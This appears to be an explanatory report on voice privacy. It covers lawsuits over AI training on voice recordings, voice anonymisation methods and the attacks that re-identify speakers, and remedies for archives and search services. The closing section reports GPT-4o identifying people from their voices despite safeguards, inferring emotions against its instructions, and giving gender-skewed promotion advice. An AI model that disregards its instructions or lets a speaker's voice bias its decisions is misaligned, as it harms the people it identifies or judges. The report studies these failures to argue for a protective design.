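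The companies' main defence is that the plaintiffs cannot show that anyone used their recordings. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple's lawyers argue the plaintiffs allege only that "their recordings are available on the internet". Meta calls the claims incorrect and says it tells people how it uses their data. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* reports that Google makes the same objection as Apple and adds that the complaint contains no specific facts showing that training extracted a voiceprint.

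Apple's objection is serious, because a recording can be online without being in a particular dataset. But only the companies know what they used. NVIDIA has never published a full list of the sources for its commercial voice models, so the plaintiffs have to infer them from smaller datasets and other lawsuits. Membership inference cannot yet prove that a recording was used. If courts demand proof before the companies have to hand over any records, a company could defeat these claims by keeping its training data secret.

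MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss the cases against them. By August the nine lawsuits were before seven judges in Chicago, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether training a model on public recordings can violate BIPA. The California case that Meta won in September, described by Kimery, was a separate dispute with one of Meta's users.

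Independent musicians have filed similar claims against Google and the AI music-generation companies Suno and Uncharted Labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). On 8 June, Google asked the court to dismiss the musicians' case against it (Google, 2026).

### The voice in NotebookLM

David Greene, who hosted *Morning Edition* on the US radio network NPR for nearly ten years, is also suing Google, but his case is mainly about imitation. Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts, and Greene says the male host sounds like him. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), which Boies Schiller Flexner filed in California in January, alleges that Google copied his tone, rhythm and mannerisms.

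*David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Google says the voice belongs to a paid professional actor. It also reports that a forensic analysis for Greene's side found with 53% to 60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. That is weak evidence even if the percentages are accurate. Two people can have similar voices, so a resemblance does not prove that a model was trained on either of them.

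Greene may not need to prove that Google trained on his broadcasts. He alleges in his complaint that it did, but he also argues that Google deliberately imitated him "regardless of the precise technical means used". In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford had a licence to use a song but hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler's recording of it. The Ninth Circuit held that Midler could sue, because permission to use the song did not include permission to imitate her voice.

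Google tried to have a federal court treat Greene's claims as copyright claims. Judge Charles Breyer refused and returned the case to state court in July (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He reasoned that Greene objected to what NotebookLM produces, not to the copying of his recordings, and that copyright does not protect a voice. He added that copyright law would displace any claim that the copying itself was unfair.

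The Chicago plaintiffs have nearly the opposite task under BIPA. They need to show that the companies took their voiceprints, but they don't have to show that any product sounds like them. The two disputes are easy to confuse because, as Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* notes, the Chicago case against Google also concerns NotebookLM.

Fame is a great advantage in a case like Greene's, since *Midler* protects distinctive voices that are widely known. Ruth could not rely on *Midler*, even if a model had trained on everything she ever recorded. She could bring a claim under BIPA if she lived in Illinois, but she would first have to find out about the training.

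*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's argument that Greene had no valid legal claim, so the company must answer his allegations. The court has not decided whether Google imitated him.

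## Can a voice be made harder to identify, or withdrawn from search?

Software can replace a speaker's voice with an artificial one before anyone publishes the recording. This makes the speaker harder to identify, though less so than early tests suggested, and the methods that hide people best tend to remove emotion or garble the words. Ruth's three recordings are already public, so the software can protect only her future recordings. For the old ones, she depends on the people who publish, host and index them.

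### Replacing the voice

*Speaker anonymisation* means altering speech to hide who is speaking while keeping the words intelligible. Suppose Ruth agrees to a second podcast interview if the host disguises her voice. A typical program extracts her words, her intonation (pitch, loudness and timing) and a speaker embedding, which represents her identity. It replaces her embedding with that of an invented person, called a pseudo-speaker, then synthesises speech from the new embedding and her own words and intonation.

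The separation is imperfect because intonation is partly a personal habit and the numbers that represent the words can retain traces of the voice. Some programs reduce these traces by replacing each moment of speech with the nearest entry in a fixed list of sounds, so two people's slightly different "ah" may become the same entry. The most thorough method transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the text, which also discards the original intonation.

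Pitch shifting, a much simpler method, makes the whole voice higher or lower but leaves the accent and rhythm unchanged, and a searcher can shift a known sample in the same way before comparing the two. A related method, which moves the resonances of the voice, gave little protection in tests by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, reported in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. They measured the attacker's equal error rate, where a higher number means better protection and 50% means that the attacker is guessing. The rate was 3.9% for untouched speech and 4.7% for the altered version, while the share of words that software transcribed wrongly rose from 1.8% to 10%.

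A third approach leaves the voice almost unchanged for human listeners but misleads the software. In 2022, O’Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, in *VoiceBlock*, trained a neural network to turn frequency bands slightly up and down many times a second. Part of the training loss is

L = max(0, P − D + κ)

where D is the distance between the embeddings of the filtered speech and the speaker's ordinary speech, P is a target distance and κ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once the filtered speech is far enough from the speaker. The researchers chose P so that about a quarter of other people would seem closer to the recording than its real speaker. A second part of the loss penalises audible changes.

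In a test with a gallery of 1,251 celebrities, the encoder used to train the filter ranked the right person first 99% of the time without the filter and 3% with it. For an encoder not used in training, the rate was 96% without the filter and 35% with it, and the right person was still among the top ten 66% of the time. A podcaster cannot know which encoder a searcher will use in five years, and the published file will not change in the meantime.

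Unlike full anonymisation, VoiceBlock would suit a podcaster whose audience knows the voice and who only wants to stay out of an automatic index. It runs on an ordinary processor with a delay of about 56 milliseconds, and listeners rated its sound quality close to the original. It would not help an employee whose manager might listen and recognise the voice.

### An attacker with the same software

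Anonymisation software can do very well in a test simply because the encoder was not trained on its output. A fair test also has to include a searcher who adapts to the software. Much of it is free to download, so a determined searcher can run it on thousands of labelled recordings and train an encoder to recognise people in the altered speech. The searcher then alters Ruth's council clip in the same way and compares it with the disguised podcast.

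The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge was a contest for voice anonymisation software. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 36 systems. An attacker trying to identify speakers had an error rate of 4.6% on unaltered speech. Only six systems raised that rate above 40%, and two of those broke the contest's rules.

The most protective system transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it, which brought the attacker to 49.5%. Transcription errors rose only from 1.85% to 3.75%, but the accuracy of emotion-recognition software fell from 71% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four emotions. The software almost never detected sadness. An interview about giving up drinking would therefore lose much of the feeling in the speaker's voice.

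Even these attackers were too weak. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up contest in which teams tried to break seven of the systems. The best attackers' error rates were 25% to 44% lower than those in the earlier contest, and the organisers concluded that the earlier contest had overestimated the protection. Against the best systems, attackers' error rates still stayed above 25%. The contest did not include the system that only read out transcripts.

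For the 2026 challenge, Miao and colleagues trained a stronger attacker, first on about 9,000 hours of speech that other programs had converted from one voice to another, then on the output of each system under test. One of their reference systems scored 34% against the 2024 attacker and 21.3% against the new one, although some of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also compares women with men. *LiveAnon*, an October 2026 paper on anonymising live speech, therefore reports its results for the two attackers separately. The organisers planned to present the 2026 entries at a workshop in Sydney, but no overall ranking appears to be public yet.

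The same plan reports results for a system that builds new speech from a transcript and an artificial voice. Attackers did little better than guessing in French, Spanish and German, with error rates of 46% to 47%, but their error rate in English was unexpectedly low, at 22.7%. The test uses audiobooks, and two passages from one novel share characters and places, so the attacker in English may have been recognising the book more than the narrator.

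Every figure so far depends on how good the attacker was. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) instead adds random noise in a way that provably limits what the output reveals. This limit also covers attackers nobody has built yet, but it offers little reassurance if the limit is loose. With the most noise, the 2024 attacker had an error rate of 41.2%.

### How much identity leaks through

The contests compare pairs of recordings. In August 2025, Seo, Aulov and colleagues at NIST published a test that was closer to a search, *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*. They examined five systems for altering live speech, all from a programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They altered phone speech from 223 people and looked for the closest matches among the original recordings.

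Every system leaked some information about the speaker's identity. With VOXLET, the weakest, the true speaker was among the 50 closest candidates 45% of the time, compared with 21% by chance, and ranked first 12.3% of the time, about 25 times the chance rate. With PHORTRESS, the best, the true speaker ranked first 0.7% of the time, barely above chance.

A year later, *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five systems on more speakers and accents. It also measured how many words transcription software got wrong and how well a classifier could still tell the speaker's sex, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

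| System | True speaker in closest 50 (2025) | Word errors (2026) | Sex still detectable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 45.1% | 24% | 0.86 |
| RASP | 24.9% | 44% | 0.92 |
| Baseline | 24.8% | no figure | 0.57 |
| SHADOW | 11.4% | 37% | 0.96 |
| PHORTRESS | 10.5% | 70% | 0.46 |

PHORTRESS hides speakers' identities best, but its 70% word error rate makes the transcripts useless, and the rate reached 82% for native Spanish speakers talking in English. SHADOW looks like the better compromise if the speaker does not mind revealing their sex. Some of the word errors would occur in recordings of this kind even without anonymisation.

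With the two best systems, the original speaker appeared in the top 50 matches half as often as chance would predict. Software that removed every trace of the speaker would score exactly at chance. The lower score suggests that the altered voice differs from the original in some regular way, which an attacker might learn. Both studies appear to have used recognisers trained only on ordinary speech, so a better-prepared attacker would probably identify more speakers.

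### Who is still exposed

An average error rate of 30% could mean that everyone has moderate protection, or that some people have almost none. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk separately for each of 4,949 Common Voice volunteers. It tested all 18 combinations of two anonymisers, three attackers and three amounts of speech. An attack succeeded if an altered recording scored higher against its true speaker than against anyone else in a gallery of 21 to 22,024 people.

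Attackers with one clip almost never linked most speakers, but with five clips, or roughly 25 seconds of speech, they did so in all 55 attempts, including those with the largest gallery. A podcast guest who talks for an hour gives an attacker far more speech than that. Each clip had a different pseudo-speaker, or invented voice, so averaging five clips probably cancels out the invented voices and leaves what the clips have in common.

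The danger to Ruth may be smaller than that result suggests. Many Common Voice volunteers record all their clips on one device, and any trace of the microphone that survives anonymisation would help the attacker. Ruth's podcast and council recordings were made on different equipment. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to judge protection by single sentences, which is how the contests judge it.

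Dufour and colleagues also asked whether the same people were always exposed. For each combination of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech, they listed roughly the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link. Only five people were on all 18 lists, while 4,300 were on at least one. They conclude that the risk comes from the combination and that no single factor explains it.

The second of those numbers is not very surprising, since 18 random quarters of the speakers would together include nearly everyone. The overlap between pairs of lists is more informative. When only one factor changed, the two lists of exposed speakers shared on average between 29% and 39% of their combined names, compared with about 14% expected for random quarters. Some people seem easier to link than others, but not reliably enough for a publisher to test Ruth's voice with one attacker and promise her that she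 is safe from another.

Anonymisers also protect some groups better than others. *VoxAnon* (Dufour, Magron and Rouvier, October 2026) tested three anonymisers against four attackers, using VoxCeleb speakers balanced by gender, age, accent and pitch. People with US accents were the easiest to identify in 10 of the 12 combinations. Where the gap between accents was largest, the attacker's error rate was 14.6% for US accents and 26.8% for Australian ones.

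This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in ordinary speaker recognition, where people with Indian accents often had the most false matches. The anonymisers seem to cause it, because on unmodified speech US voices were the easiest to identify for only one of the four attackers. The anonymisers may reproduce US speech in more detail because they were trained on more of it, but the experiment did not test this. Each accent had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so a few distinctive voices could have strongly affected the results.

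A careless test can show the wrong group as the easiest to identify. When the researchers halved the number of Indian speakers in the test, Indian accents became the easiest to identify in 69% of attacks, even though the training data was balanced.

### What altering the sound cannot do

Anonymising a recording does not change copies that already exist. If the podcast host replaced Ruth's old episode with a disguised version, anyone who had downloaded the original could still search with it, and her voice embedding would remain in any index that already included it. The replacement might even draw attention to her. Both versions would contain the same words, so a text search would be enough to match them.

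Altering a voice also cannot hide someone whose words identify her, as the experiments with language models and written accounts showed. Ruth's new interview could have a perfect artificial voice and still mention a depot, a town and an employer. An editor who wants to protect her also has to cut or bleep those details, then check what the remaining ones reveal together. Voice filters are easier to sell, perhaps because this editing takes judgment and makes the interview less interesting.

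### Measures for publishers and archives

Publishers can disguise a voice before release by shifting its pitch or having an actor read the words. Broadcasters have long done this, and it mainly protects anonymous interviewees. The evidence above favours using an actor, because a new reading removes both the voice and the intonation, while pitch shifting gives a false sense of safety. But listeners lose the speaker's emotion and some of their ability to judge whether she is sincere, and researchers who study accents or speech disorders lose the features they study.

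Altering voices in recordings of council meetings makes little sense, because residents state their names anyway and the public has an interest in an authentic record.

An archive can instead restrict the original and publish a transcript or an altered version. Historians and linguists would apply for access to the original and agree not to identify private speakers. This protects people from casual searchers and from companies that copy everything they can download. But applying takes researchers time, and officials could use the restrictions to keep reporters out, the same complaint that the journalists in the rap sheet case have made for decades. Mozilla requires Common Voice users to agree not to identify speakers, but anyone can accept the terms.

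A milder version lets people play recordings one at a time but blocks bulk downloads. A resident could still watch the depot debate, while a company trying to index ten years of meetings would have to work much harder. This restores a little of the old difficulty of searching without closing the archive to anyone.

### Measures for search services and vendors

Delisting means a search service stops returning someone's recordings while they stay online. Google has done this for name searches in Europe since the *Google Spain* ruling, and the GDPR's rights to object and to demand erasure should apply to a voice index too. Delisting would help Ruth most, because it is the only measure here that works on recordings already published.

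Delisting would require the service to recognise Ruth in each new recording so that it could keep her out of the results. It would need to store her embedding on a block list and compare every new voice with it, so she would have to give a voice sample to the company she wants to avoid. A false match would do less harm than in an ordinary search because it would only hide a stranger's recording, so the service could use a low threshold and catch most of Ruth's. The main harm would be to reporters and historians if property developers and former mayors also asked for delisting, and someone would have to decide those requests.

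Vendors can also limit whom a customer may enrol. For example, the software could accept a new voice only after the speaker reads aloud a random sentence on the screen, which nobody could take from an old recording. This check would stop a customer from enrolling Ruth with two minutes of council audio, though a good voice clone might defeat it. SpeechLab's consent rule for uploads also limits enrolment, and Apple sets a similar limit on voice imitation in Personal Voice.

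Such a rule would prevent a historian from tracing an activist who has died, and a reporter from tracing the unnamed developer, unless the vendor made exceptions. A local station could choose a simpler compromise and enrol only councillors and staff. Viewers would still get a readable transcript with the names they most need, and residents would appear under labels such as "speaker 14" unless they gave their names. These limits would not restrict anyone who runs a free encoder on their own laptop.

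### Giving a language model only the words

For audio language models, He and colleagues propose following the *principle of least privilege*, a computer security rule from the 1970s that each part of a system should get only the information it needs for its job. A bank teller, for example, can see a customer's balance but not her credit history. Similarly, a voice assistant that sets timers needs the words of a request but not the voice, so a separate program should transcribe the speech and pass on only the text.

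The main argument for this is that withholding information from a model works better than instructing the model not to use it. GPT-4o named public figures from their voices despite its training to refuse, and He and colleagues found the same weakness with emotions. They told the model not to infer emotions in a workplace, then asked it to do so for a law office. It refused for only 43% of audio clips, but refused every time when it had only the transcript.

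A voice can also influence a model's decisions about the speaker when nobody has asked the model to analyse the voice. The researchers played GPT-4o the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (35%). The sample was small, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. But a model that received only text would have had the same input each time, so the speaker's voice could not have affected its recommendation.

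Critics could object that training models to refuse is simpler than building separate systems, and that images raise the same problems. Although He and colleagues accept that better refusals might work in principle, they argue that audio differs from images because a transcript preserves most of what many tasks need. A description of a photograph usually loses far more.

Transcripts lose sarcasm, hesitation and laughter, and a pronunciation tutor needs sound. For tasks that need audio, the researchers suggest removing only the features that identify the speaker before the model receives the recording. They also suggest anonymising the voices in training data so that a model never learns to connect a voice with a name. Both ideas rely on the kind of software that VoicePrivacy attackers have repeatedly defeated, so transcripts are safer for now.

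Companies have already used this design. Early versions of Siri and Alexa, and ChatGPT's first voice mode, transcribed speech before a language model processed it. Many newer models take in sound directly, which makes them better at conversation, so developers would have to give up some quality to return to the old design.

The design protects people who talk to an assistant and people whose recordings someone else uploads. If Ruth's former partner gave her podcast to a chatbot and asked who was speaking, the chatbot would receive only a transcript of her words. But the company would still receive the audio, and could run a speaker encoder on it at any time unless it deleted the file after transcribing it.
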